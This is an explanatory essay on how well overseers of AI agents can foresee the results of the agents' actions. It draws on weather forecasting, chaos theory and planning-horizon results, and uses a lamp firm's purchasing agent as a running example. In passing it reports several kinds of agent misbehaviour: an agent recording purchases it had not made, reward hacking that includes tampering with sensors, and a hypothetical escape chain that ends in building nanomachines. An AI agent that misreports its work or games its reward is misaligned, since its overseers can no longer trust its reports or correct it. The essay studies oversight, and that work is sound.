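# How far ahead overseers can predict the consequences of an autonomous agent's actions

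## Judging an agent by its steps, its predicted results or its observed results

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, with software tools or in some other environment, to complete a task. Its overseer is the person, team or other AI system that approves, blocks, scores or corrects those actions. Agents already spend money for their users. Companies using Amazon's AWS Marketplace can give an agent a budget and rules for choosing what software to buy, as Shao reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (2026).

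An overseer can judge an action by the step itself, by the results the overseer expects from it, or by the results that actually follow. Under process-based supervision the overseer looks at the agent's steps, reasons and methods and does not wait for results. Under outcome-based supervision the overseer goes by results, and here one name covers two rather different practices. In a foresight judgement the overseer predicts what the action will bring about and gives a verdict before any of it happens. In a hindsight judgement the verdict comes afterwards, once the results are in or a simulation has produced some. (A simulated result is of course a prediction too, and only as good as the simulator.)

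A foresight judgement fails when the prediction is wrong, while a hindsight judgement can be accurate but come too late to prevent damage. If an agent takes an irreversible action and only then asks, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that emergency stops and rollbacks may do nothing once an agent has taken consequential, irreversible steps.

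Researchers who train models distinguish outcome supervision from process supervision by the feedback that comes with each attempt at a task. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines outcome supervision as learning from pairs (τ, R), where τ is the full sequence of steps in one attempt and R is its final result. Process supervision adds a label for each step, marking it as valid or invalid. Labels can also come every k steps, which is nearly full process supervision when k = 1 and outcome supervision once k reaches the length of the task. Both kinds of supervision include τ in the data, so an overseer with a complete log of the agent's actions is still using outcome supervision if the final result alone decides the grade.

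### The purchasing example

Suppose a small lamp company lets an agent run its purchasing for a month. The agent has a budget, a list of parts and stock levels, a web browser, an email account and access to the ordering system. The company's owner is the overseer. On day 3, the agent proposes buying glass shades from a new supplier that charges 8 percent less than the current one. The new supplier wants a first order large enough to last three months, and the current supplier will withdraw the company's discount if orders stop.

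An owner who supervises process reads the proposal on day 3 and checks how the agent arrived at it, including whether it got more than one quote, confirmed that the supplier exists, read the terms for breakages, counted the lost discount and stayed inside its budget. An owner who judges by foresight also decides on day 3, but does so by predicting whether the shades will arrive on time and intact, and whether the saving will last the year. An owner who judges by hindsight has little evidence on day 3. The order confirmation may come on day 4, the first delivery on day 10, the month's accounts on day 30, and the record of cracked shades and customer returns over the following year. By day 10 the firm has paid for three months of glass, so the hindsight verdict comes too late to stop this purchase, though it can still improve the next decision or serve to train the agent.

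The example is invented, but something similar happened in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices with the help of Andon Labs, a company that sets up AI-run businesses. Claudius could research and compare suppliers online, but Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that the agent would have to check with a human before buying. An employee proposed that the shop contract in advance to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed now. Claudius and a second agent, which Anthropic had installed as its manager, were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. That employee could identify the problem by knowing the rule, without predicting the January price of onions. The managing agent was also an overseer, but it missed the problem. Anthropic observed that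 it shared many of Claudius's blind spots, since both ran on the same underlying model.

The three verdicts can also differ on a single piece of work. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 journalists sent purchase requests to an Andon Labs agent before a conference. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before. The goods barely arrived in time. An overseer who scored the final result would have passed the agent. One who relied on its notes halfway through would have counted the false purchases as observed results, and one who examined its steps would presumably have failed it.

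Simulation lets overseers see results sooner. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year and faces problems such as adversarial suppliers and delayed deliveries. But Anthropic found that such simulations have limits and that agents' real-world performance is "very hard to forecast".

Nobody would want the lamp firm's owner to examine every action this closely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that humans cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which developers and deployers should match to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. The supplier switch seems a reasonable place for such a decision because it is expensive and awkward to undo. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*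 (2026) would move the human's part to before the agent starts. On day 0 the owner would write down the agent's rules, its limits and the conditions for escalation. Instead of making a forecast about one supplier, the owner would then have to predict which situations will need a rule. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing before deployment cannot cover all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures, because people build agents to be flexible and no one can list them all beforehand. The same problem seems to apply to the owner's rules.

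### Lead time, base rate, skill and the predictability horizon

Whether foresight judgement is any good is a question about forecasts, and meteorologists have the most developed vocabulary for it. Lead time is how far ahead a forecast reaches. For an agent one can count it in hours or days, or in the number of actions the agent takes in between. The base rate is how often an event happens in general, and it serves as the forecast that requires no knowledge of the case; meteorologists call it climatology. Skill is how much better a forecast is than the base rate. The glossary entry *Skill* of the American Meteorological Society compares a forecaster's errors with those of a reference technique, and a common form of the comparison is

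skill = 1 − (error of the forecast) / (error of the reference).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one as accurate as the reference has a skill of 0, and a less accurate one has negative skill.

If one new supplier in five delivers late in any given month, an owner who knows nothing about a particular supplier can forecast a 20 percent chance of late delivery every time. The owner's score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a late delivery and 0 for a punctual one. The constant forecast scores 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If an owner who studies each supplier scores 0.12 on deliveries in the first month, the skill is 1 − 0.12/0.16 = 0.25. If the same owner scores 0.16 on deliveries in the sixth month, studying the suppliers has not improved the forecasts at that lead time, and at 0.18 the owner would have done better to forecast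 20 percent every time.

An overseer can have an excellent record on short-term questions without having any skill at prediction or learning anything about the proposals. If 98 in 100 orders go through, an owner who always predicts success will be right 98 percent of the time.

The predictability horizon is the lead time at which forecasts of a stated quantity stop being useful, given a stated tolerance. Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, set it at the lead time when a set of weather simulations stops being more skilful than the base rate, which is the climatological distribution. They found that this horizon depends on the variable, the region, and the scale in space and time. Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, leave the cut-off to the forecast's users. Their method requires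 choosing a variable that matters, a measure of how closely the forecast matches the truth, and a threshold for "good enough". The horizon is the point at which the average forecast drops below that threshold.

These choices greatly affect the answer. Petchey and colleagues reanalysed forecasts for a plankton community from the Baltic Sea, which other researchers had kept in a laboratory for about eight years, and found different forecast horizons for different groups of organisms in the same tank. They describe their threshold, an r-squared of 0.6 between predicted and observed values, as arbitrary. In one of their simulations, which included evolution, a community's total biomass stayed predictable for longer than the abundance of a single species. They also cite a case in which certainty about a population's risk of near-extinction was high for the near and far future but low in between,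 so forecasting skill need not fall steadily with lead time.

On day 3, the lamp firm's owner might ask, "Will the order go through?" This is about an event a day or so ahead that the ordering system will record. The owner might also ask, "Will the firm be better off in a year?" A forecaster can't yet be right or wrong about that, because the question doesn't specify whether "better off" means more cash, a higher margin or fewer angry customers, how large the improvement must be, or what the year should be compared with. The natural comparison is with the year the firm would have had with its old supplier, which nobody will ever observe. The question is therefore just as hard to answer after the year is over, since the accounts will show what the firm earned but not what the switch contributed. As worded, the question has no horizon, but there is one for "Will the firm spend less on shades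 over the next twelve months than over the last twelve, to within 5 percent?"

The practical limit is how far ahead a forecaster can predict with the model and data they have, and the intrinsic limit is how far ahead they could predict with a near-perfect model and near-perfect data. According to the American Meteorological Society's entry on *predictability*, imperfect knowledge and models always limit prediction, and some limits may remain even with arbitrarily accurate ones. The owner could extend the practical limit by reading the new supplier's accounts, but is unlikely to foresee a fire at the glassworks in month seven, however much they read.

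In research on agents, "horizon" usually refers to the task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions it takes to complete. It distinguishes this from autonomy time, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a fixed reliability. Neither quantity measures how far ahead anyone can predict the results of an agent's actions.

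### What the overseer has to predict

A forecast about the supplier switch has three parts. The owner must predict how the world will respond, including whether the new supplier will deliver on time, what glass will cost, and how the old supplier will react. The owner must also predict what the agent will do next, because the switch is one of perhaps several hundred actions it will take that month. If the first crate arrives broken, the agent may return it, reorder from the old supplier at the higher price, or cut an order for lamp bases to make up the loss. Finally, the owner must predict how people will value the result. Accepting slower delivery for an 8 percent saving may seem well worth it in a quiet March and a serious mistake in November, when a large customer is waiting.

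Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, similarly separate the behaviour of the environment, the behaviour of the AI system, and validity, which is whether the result is acceptable on some measure such as performance or safety. They rate the reducible part of the uncertainty as very hard to predict for the environment, hard for the AI system, and potentially predictable for validity. Their standard example is a self-driving car. A passenger cannot foresee every movement of the wheel or of the other traffic, but does not need to if they can tell in advance whether the car will arrive safely.

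This is a point in favour of foresight judgement, since the owner of the lamp firm likewise does not need the agent's every email. The drawback, which Zhou and colleagues point out, is that the prediction has to take the person and the circumstances as inputs. A car that takes a gentle detour may be doing the right thing for a passenger who asked for the shortest way home but has just eaten a heavy dinner. They also define unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any predictor with given resources can reach, so the same agent can be predictable to an AI overseer with a day to spare and unpredictable to an owner with ten minutes. A predictable agent is not necessarily a good one, and their example of a perfectly predictable system is one that always gives the wrong answer.

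### The case for supervising process

The best-known argument for avoiding such forecasts is in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which the machine learning lab Ought published in April 2022. It places systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. Designers build process-based systems from task decompositions that humans can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps, and optimise outcome-based systems end to end against final results. Ought expected most systems to fall somewhere in between, and illustrated the range with a business adviser. The outcome-based adviser learns from business returns and favours actions that look good in hindsight. The process-based adviser imitates actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools. An adviser in the middle starts from the actions that humans would choose in advance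 and uses a black-box predictor of long-term measures to pick among those that look similarly good.

The first part of the argument concerns tasks whose results arrive late or never, such as policy, long-range forecasting and institutional planning. Collecting outcome data for these tasks ranges from expensive to impossible, so systems that learn from outcomes will get good at predicting "30-minute consequences, not 30-year consequences". If people can break a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, they can demonstrate and grade the short ones now. Engineers had grounds to expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work before anyone had seen it work, because they understood its deployment plan and its modules well. The second part concerns reward hacking, which is earning a high score in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Any measure of results is a stand-in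 for what people want, and a capable enough system will raise the measure in whatever way is easiest, including tampering with the sensors.

Ought conceded that in computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had replaced more structured ones and performed much better. In the comments on *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, one reader doubted that anyone running a process-based system would resist the pressure to optimise it for the final measure. Another thought that a complex process might be harder to make safe than a system with one clear objective, in which case people should use their limited supervision to specify the outcome better. More recent work on agents has moved partly towards Ought's position. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers, observed that a single final reward or pass mark becomes less informative as tasks grow longer, and that researchers respond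 by adding step-level signals. They warn that the step-level signals used in training and those used in evaluation may be based on the same mistaken idea of progress.

In the business adviser example, the process-based version relies on what "looks good in foresight", and for a supplier switch that is hard to separate from a prediction about deliveries and costs. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, makes this dependence on prediction explicit for a version proposed by the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which an auditor grades a proposed step without carrying it out. Researchers have since tried this scheme in training. Under it, the consequences of a step matter to the agent only to the extent that the auditor anticipates them and has an opinion about them. Byrnes also doubts that auditors can know enough. An agent designing an airplane might propose asking a bolt supplier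 what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This could be an excellent step, but an auditor would have to understand much of the design to pick it out from a thousand similar emails that lead nowhere.

Process-based supervision still requires some prediction. A rule such as "get three quotes" lets the owner judge a step without forecasting this supplier's deliveries, but the owner has reason to trust the rule only if firms that followed it have tended to do well, and only while the present case resembles theirs. The argument for process is strongest if forecasts of particular results quickly stop being more accurate than the base rate while such rules keep working. If that happens within a week, an owner who approves a three-month order on its predicted results is relying on the base rate, perhaps without knowing it. There is much less reason to give up forecasts about suppliers if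 they stay useful for a year.

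## Mathematical arguments: how forecast errors grow, and whether a goal-seeking agent escapes them

Whether the lamp firm's owner can foresee the results of a three-month order depends on how fast a small error about the present grows into a large one about the future. Three of the ways errors can grow are simple enough to work out by hand, and they lead to quite different conclusions about whether better information is worth getting.

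### One growth rate

In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's error about the present is δ, the largest error they can tolerate is Δ, and errors double every D days. After t days the error is δ × 2^(t/D), and it reaches Δ at

horizon = D × log₂(Δ/δ).

*Predictability in the large* (Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues, 1996) gives the same quantity as (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ), where λ is the leading Lyapunov exponent, the average rate of exponential growth. The paper calls this a rough estimate. The growth rate varies over time, and the formula holds only while the error is small.

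If the error doubles every 2 days and starts at 1/100 of the tolerance, the horizon is 2 × log₂(100), or 13.3 days. Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the initial data adds 2 × log₂(10), or 6.6 days. To predict 60 days ahead, the forecaster would need data about ten million times as accurate as at the start. Loosening the tolerance tenfold also adds 6.6 days and requires no better data, provided the user can accept the larger error.

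Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, applied this reasoning to an idealised pinball table in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023). A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the next. If the ball is slightly off its expected path, it hits a disk's curved edge at a slightly different angle, and the actual and expected paths spread apart until the next disk. The error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, after 12 bounces it is 5¹² times as large, or 2.4 cm, and the ball may miss a disk that the forecaster expected it to hit in the centre. By the same arithmetic, a forecaster could predict about three bounces with a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, and fewer than nine more with one a million times as accurate.

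### Many scales of motion

Under the first formula, a forecaster can always predict further ahead with better data, even if the improvement needed becomes absurdly large. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that this isn't true of certain deterministic fluid systems, which he called "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". In such a system, two states that differ only by a small observational error become as different as two states picked at random within a finite time, and shrinking the error cannot lengthen that time.

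He reasons from the fact that a storm contains clouds, which contain eddies. Errors about small motions grow faster than errors about large ones. An error confined to the smallest eddies soon ruins the forecast of those eddies, then spreads to eddies twice the size, which takes somewhat longer, and so on up to the storm. The forecast of the storm lasts for the sum of these times. Observing a finer scale adds one more time to the sum, shorter than any of the others.

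Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a simple version of the argument. If a weather model predicts storms 7 days ahead, halving the size of its grid boxes adds 3.5 days, assuming errors at the newly resolved scale double twice as fast. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and infinitely many halvings would extend the forecast to a total of (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) × 7 = 14 days.

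The standard theory of turbulence, due to Kolmogorov, supplies a less convenient ratio. As Aurell and colleagues explain, errors at a given scale grow over roughly the time an eddy of that size takes to turn over, which is proportional to its size to the power 2/3. Each halving of scale therefore multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the largest scale takes 5 days, the total is

5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

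The first four scales account for 11.4 of those days, and the infinitely many smaller ones account for the remaining 2.1. In a talk reprinted as *The Butterfly Effect* (2020), Lorenz said that halving the observation error in the finer structure of the weather would be "a formidable task" and would extend acceptable forecasts of the coarser structure by hours or less.

The limit exists only because the times shrink quickly enough, and how quickly they shrink depends on how much energy the small motions carry. If energy falls with wavenumber k (the number of waves per unit of distance) as k^(−p), the time for errors to grow varies as k^((p−3)/2). Kolmogorov's value of p is 5/3, giving the power −2/3 used above. At p = 3 errors take equally long to grow at every scale, so the sum of the times has no limit. This dependence on p matters because, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model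 for the predictability of flows*, the main criticism of Lorenz's model is that he used equations for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for an energy spectrum with p = 5/3. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) went further and argued that in two-dimensional flow the interactions among many scales can make large motions more predictable.

Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the finite limit is a rigorous property of the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluids. Viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies, and in Aurell and colleagues' analysis, errors smaller than those eddies grow exponentially at a very fast rate. Better data would then always extend the forecast, but so slightly that a forecaster would hardly notice. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found that the initial errors were greatest at the longest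 wavelengths, which suggests that mistakes about large features often spoil present regional forecasts before small ones have had time to spread to larger scales.

Lorenz's argument does not carry over directly to human affairs such as purchasing. Nobody has derived a ratio like 0.63 for purchasing, and without one there is no reason to expect a finite sum. Still, events in the lamp firm also run at different speeds. A packing mistake plays out in hours, a late delivery in days and a lost customer in months. If the small, fast events keep disturbing the large, slow ones, as in Lorenz's argument, then making the logs of the agent's work more detailed would improve foresight less and less.

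### A constant chance of error at each step

Suppose a forecaster predicts each step of an agent's work correctly 95 percent of the time, given that all the earlier predictions were right. The chance of predicting all of the first n steps correctly is 0.95ⁿ. It falls to one half at n = ln(0.5)/ln(0.95), or about 13.5 steps, and to 0.6 percent after 100.

The three examples give nearly the same number only because of the values chosen for them, and improvements affect them very differently. Cutting the error rate tenfold, from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, moves the halfway point from 13.5 steps to 138. When errors grow at a single rate, a tenfold improvement adds 6.6 days however long the horizon already is, and with many scales it may add a few hours. An overseer should therefore find out which kind of error limits the forecast before paying for better information.

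In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman apply similar arithmetic to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. If each action has some chance of leading to a dead end, and the reward comes only after H actions, the agent's chance of receiving a useful signal falls exponentially with H.

The weak assumption here is that events never return to the predicted course after a mistake. Suppose instead that events on course have a 5 percent chance of leaving it at each step, and that once they have left, there is a 20 percent chance at each step that someone brings them back. Let s be the share of the time that events are on course. In the long run departures and returns balance, so 0.05 × s = 0.20 × (1 − s), which gives s = 0.8. The forecast that events will be on course is then right about 80 percent of the time at both step 50 and step 1,000.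 With a modest ability to recover, the forecast's accuracy levels off instead of decaying exponentially, and an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes has that ability.

### What stays predictable past the horizon

Each of these horizons applies to a particular quantity. The ball on Heninger's table moves at constant speed, so a forecaster who cannot predict its position after 50 bounces can still predict its speed exactly. Physicists call such a quantity conserved, and a business has rough equivalents. Glass shades that have left the storeroom must be in a lamp, in a customer's house or in a bin, and money spent on one order cannot pay for another.

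Averages can sometimes be predicted further ahead than details. Lorenz suggested in his talk that weekly average temperature and weekly total rainfall may be predictable at ranges where whole weather patterns are not. Suppose the lamp firm takes on 100 new suppliers, each with an independent one-in-five chance of delivering late. The expected number of late suppliers is 20, with a standard deviation of 4. The owner cannot say which suppliers will be late but can be fairly confident that the total will be between 12 and 28. That range would no longer be reliable in a port strike, because the delays would share a cause and would not cancel out.

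Averages, too, can be predicted only so far ahead. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, speculated that annual means might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year means twenty years ahead but not a hundred. He also pointed to periodic changes, such as the seasons, and slow variables as sources of predictability. Sea-surface temperature, for example, changes more slowly than the weather and influences it, so a forecaster who knows the state of the ocean may be able to predict whether a season will be warmer than usual. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, warn that the statistics of chaotic motion are reliable in simple chaotic systems, but in others they change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

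Long-range success of this kind is easy to overrate. Lorenz noted that predicting that the next ice age will not have begun a century from now would be an excellent forecast if judged against the very long-term average. The same forecast has no skill when judged against the base rate for recent centuries.

Finally, some variables stay predictable because a mechanism keeps them within limits. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees whatever the weather, and a hard spending limit in an ordering system caps an agent's monthly spending. The forecaster has to trust the mechanism but can ignore most of the disturbances it corrects. Much of the debate about chaos and AI is about how much can be kept predictable this way.

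### The case that chaos limits oversight

Heninger concluded from pinball that the limit of 12 bounces applies to any intelligence, however good its simulation, because nobody can place or measure a ball more precisely than the scale of an atom. If the effects of an agent's actions pass through chaotic systems, an overseer cannot overcome this kind of limit by hiring a better forecaster or using a larger AI model.

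It is less certain how much of the world is chaotic. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives weather as the classic case and says traffic, food webs and markets are probably chaotic to some degree, though this is hard to prove. It also finds evidence of chaos in parts of the human brain, where errors typically grow in under a second. AI Impacts accepts that people still predict one another's behaviour every day, since some of what a brain does isn't chaotic and some of the chaos has steady statistics.

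The agent faces the same limits as its overseer. AI Impacts considers a story in which a very capable, confined AI says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice towards the next person they meet, starting a chain of events that ends in factories for deadly nanomachines. No intelligence could forecast such a chain. Chaos therefore gives overseers some protection from elaborate schemes, but none from harm the agent causes without planning it.

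A bolder argument is that designers can never know whether an agent's reward is complete, and that a capable agent will eventually exploit what is missing. An agent trained by reinforcement learning optimizes only what its reward includes, so the designer must include everything that matters. But when a forecast about a complex system fails, the designer often can't tell whether a variable was missing or known variables were measured too coarsely. An agent rewarded only for profits in financial markets, for example, may find strategies whose harm nobody foresaw.

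The thermostat is a counterexample to this argument as a general claim. Its designer needs to state the desired temperature, measure it and correct it quickly, but doesn't need to predict the room's temperature months ahead. Reward hacking would also remain possible in a fully predictable world, because designers would still have to specify which futures people want. A narrower claim is more plausible. Some things people want, such as a firm's good reputation or its margin over a year, show up only in distant results, which nobody can measure in time to correct the agent. In those cases a foresight judgement does depend on a long forecast, and chaos can make it worthless.

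### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger observed that professional pinball players do much better than chance. They catch the ball on a flipper, send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and keep it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. Commenters on the forum LessWrong thought this undid his conclusion in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. They pointed out that experts can keep a ball in play for days, until fatigue stops them, and that control systems hold the chaotic plasma inside fusion reactors by reacting very fast, without being especially clever. They thought fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another.

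The first formula lets us check this. Suppose errors double every 2 days, and someone measures the system once a day to within 1 unit and corrects it. Between corrections the error grows by a factor of 2^(1/2), so it never exceeds about 1.4 units, no matter how long this continues. If corrections come every 10 days, the error reaches 32 units, and without any corrections it passes 100 units after 13.3 days. The forecaster therefore needs to predict only as far as the next correction, regardless of how far away the final goal is.

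This seems to me to be the strongest argument that long tasks need not require long forecasts.

It also shows that the argument holds only if someone stays in contact with the system and can act. AI Impacts makes the same point about weather, which people could control only by adjusting their inputs daily. The glass order doesn't meet this condition because daily corrections can't undo it, so the owner has to forecast the full three months. An overseer needs to predict as far ahead as the next point at which somebody can still change course without much loss.

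Steering also makes some things about the agent easier to predict. Almost anyone can predict that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, will beat them at chess, even though predicting its every move would require playing as well as it does. Barak and Edelman note that chess experts often cannot explain a particular move by AlphaZero but can often see by the end of the game what it was pursuing.

But this works only for the outcomes the agent controls. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature predictable by burning more gas in cold weather, so the gas bill varies with the winter. During a shortage, an agent that must keep shades in stock will pay more, badger suppliers or take deliveries meant for another product line. Its success makes the stock level easy to forecast, but the shortage then affects prices, relationships and other people's work. These may be harder to predict than they would have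 been without the agent, and they are often what an overseer most needs to know about.

Other people also correct for disturbances, which makes the problem less severe. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* remarked that a small intervention is less likely to grow into a large effect on people who correct their own affairs quickly. For example, a supplier who receives a rude email may phone the owner. Damage is likely to last where nobody is watching the affected variable, or where the people watching it can't reverse the change.

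### Whether long-range planning pays

If everyone's predictions get worse further into the future, an agent may gain little by planning far ahead. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue, in an essay available by March 2023, that better information processing helps less as the forecast horizon lengthens. A sophisticated weather model is much more accurate than a simple one over a few days, but further out the accuracy of both approaches that of a simple rule. They expect AI to have a larger advantage as an engineer than as a chief executive, because others can test an engineer's work soon after it is finished, while an executive's strategy takes years to evaluate.

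Their evidence from human careers is thin. They cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests, in which male doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. They reason that if raw intelligence were the key to long-term decisions, leaders would come from the very top of the range. AI Impacts replied that firms may also select for other traits, such as charisma, which would produce the same figures. It accepted that extra intelligence helps less in a chaotic setting, but doubted that the gain falls close to zero, since finding and using good rules of thumb is itself difficult. A reader of the essay objected that an AI system needs only one long-range strategy that works, so the argument would have to rule out all of them.

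The essay's claim that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings is now dated, but its argument about forecasting doesn't depend on that claim. Barak and Edelman contrast an AI adviser, which explains how a decision should improve some measure that people understand, with an AI chief executive, whose strategy has no short explanation and succeeds only if everyone follows it to the end. If long forecasts are poor, an overseer has grounds to distrust the chief executive's plan, however intelligent the AI is, because it depends on many distant predictions all coming true.

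The advice to look less far ahead has firmer mathematical support. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies a planner that learns a model of its world from limited data and then chooses the plan that looks best in the model. The planner multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. This gives a planning horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.9 means looking about 10 steps ahead and γ = 0.99 about 100. The true goal has a fixed discount factor, γ*, but the planner may plan with a smaller γ, and the paper examines when it should.

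They proved that, with high probability, the loss from planning this way is no more than the sum of two terms:

(γ* − γ) / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) × R, and

2R / (1 − γ)² × √(ln(2SAΠ/c) / 2n).

Here R is the largest possible reward per step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of plans that could be optimal at that γ, c is the chance that the bound fails, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. The first term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and it disappears when γ = γ*. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It shrinks as data accumulate but grows quickly with the horizon. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor in front of the square root by 100. With little data, the best planning horizon is shorter than the true one.

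The explanation is overfitting, or fitting a rule to accidents in the data. A short-sighted planner has few plans to choose from. As γ rises, the number of candidate plans grows, and some will look excellent only because the model overestimates them. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, Jiang and colleagues' result implies that the number of candidates can grow from 1 to at least 256.

The bound is loose. With γ* = 0.99, the largest possible total reward is 100R, and at γ = 0.9 the first term alone is 90R. The experiments are more persuasive. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds of that size and built models from 2, 5, 10 or 20 observations of each action in each state. As the planning horizon grew, plans looked steadily better inside the model, but their performance in the generated world first improved and then got worse. The best horizon was longer when the models were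 built from more data.

These results come from tiny artificial worlds and concern a planner, not an overseer. But an overseer who asks an agent for twenty proposals and approves the one with the best forecast for the year is doing the same kind of search. They are liable to pick the proposal whose results the forecast overestimates most. Choosing by a forecast of the first month might work better, even if the overseer cares about the whole year.

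The best cut-off varies from decision to decision. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a planner that sets its horizon for each state based on how much error its model accumulates around that state, and reports that this made learning significantly more efficient. Similarly, an overseer could look further ahead on a repeat order from a familiar supplier than on a first order from a new one.

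### What past behaviour reveals about new situations

An overseer must predict the agent as well as the world, and the obvious evidence is the agent's past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, Google DeepMind, 2025) works out how much an overseer can infer from that evidence, under assumptions that favour the overseer. The agent always chooses the action with the highest expected value according to its own model of cause and effect, and its beliefs about the effects of each action are correct in the setting where people have observed it. The overseer sees the circumstances, the actions and the results, but not the agent's model.

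Bellot and colleagues consider a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1, where blood pressure also affects the outcome. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Two causal models can agree on everything observed so far but differ about these patients. In the first, treatment 1 succeeds for 80 percent of them and treatment 0 for 20 percent. In the second, treatment 1 succeeds for 40 percent and treatment 0 for 80 percent. The AI might hold either model, so overseers cannot tell from its flawless record which treatment it will choose.

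An overseer can sometimes exclude an action. In this example, the overseer could exclude treatment 0 if two observed frequencies added up to more than 1: how often treatment 1 went with that blood pressure and a good outcome, and how often treatment 0 went with it and a bad outcome. Neither frequency can exceed the share of patients who had that blood pressure, which was 40 percent. The sum therefore cannot exceed 0.8, and no record of results, however long, could exclude treatment 0. If 90 percent of the observed patients had had that blood pressure, such a record could have excluded a treatment. Observing the agent in several different settings also narrows the possibilities.

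Bellot and colleagues prove, however, that past behaviour rules out no action when the overseer and the agent know that something has changed but not how. Some information about the new setting, such as the age and blood pressure of the new patients, can help, though in their example it wasn't enough. They also prove that behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person's group does not affect the result. Behaviour can place only rough limits on how much harm the agent believes it is causing.

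Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. If the agent's beliefs are only approximately correct, its preferences could fall within a wider range. If it pursues a stand-in for the measured goal and the overseer knows nothing about how the two are related, the overseer can't use its record to predict its choices in a new setting.

These theorems do not depend on how much time has passed. An agent may be as predictable in a year as it is tomorrow if its circumstances stay within what the overseer has seen, but an unfamiliar change in a supplier's terms may make it unpredictable this afternoon. Time matters because circumstances have more chances to change over a longer period. The theorems also apply only to an overseer who relies on behaviour and results. An overseer who can read the agent's reasons, or test what it believes about cause and effect, has evidence that could distinguish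 the two medical models before the first new patient arrives.

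## Measurements from weather forecasting: where the two-week limit comes from and how firm it is

The formulas for error growth can give almost any horizon, depending on their inputs. Meteorologists have spent sixty years estimating those inputs for the atmosphere, and their best-known result is that nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead. This limit comes partly from measurements and partly from models, and some meteorologists now dispute it.

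### Two ways to measure a limit

One way to measure the limit is to score forecasts against the weather that followed. Meteorologists usually score the 500-hPa height, the altitude at which air pressure falls to about half its sea-level value, because maps of it show the large highs and lows that govern day-to-day weather. They subtract the seasonal average from the forecast and observed maps, then correlate what is left. This anomaly correlation is 1 if the two patterns match and 0 if they are unrelated, and forecasters usually call a forecast useful down to 0.6. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best single forecasts reached about 10 days by that standard, up from 7 three decades earlier. Forecasters who deal with the public are more cautious, and *New Research Confirms it* (Satterfield, 2019) puts a reliable forecast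 at about 7 days.

The 0.6 threshold is a convention, but it is close to the correlation at which a forecast does no better than the base rate, which here means always predicting the seasonal average. Suppose the forecast departures from the seasonal average have the same variance, σ², as the real ones, and their correlation is r. The forecast then has a mean squared error of 2σ²(1 − r), while always predicting the seasonal average gives an error of σ². The skill, which is the fraction by which the forecast reduces that error, is therefore 2r − 1. This is 0.2 at a correlation of 0.6 and zero at 0.5.

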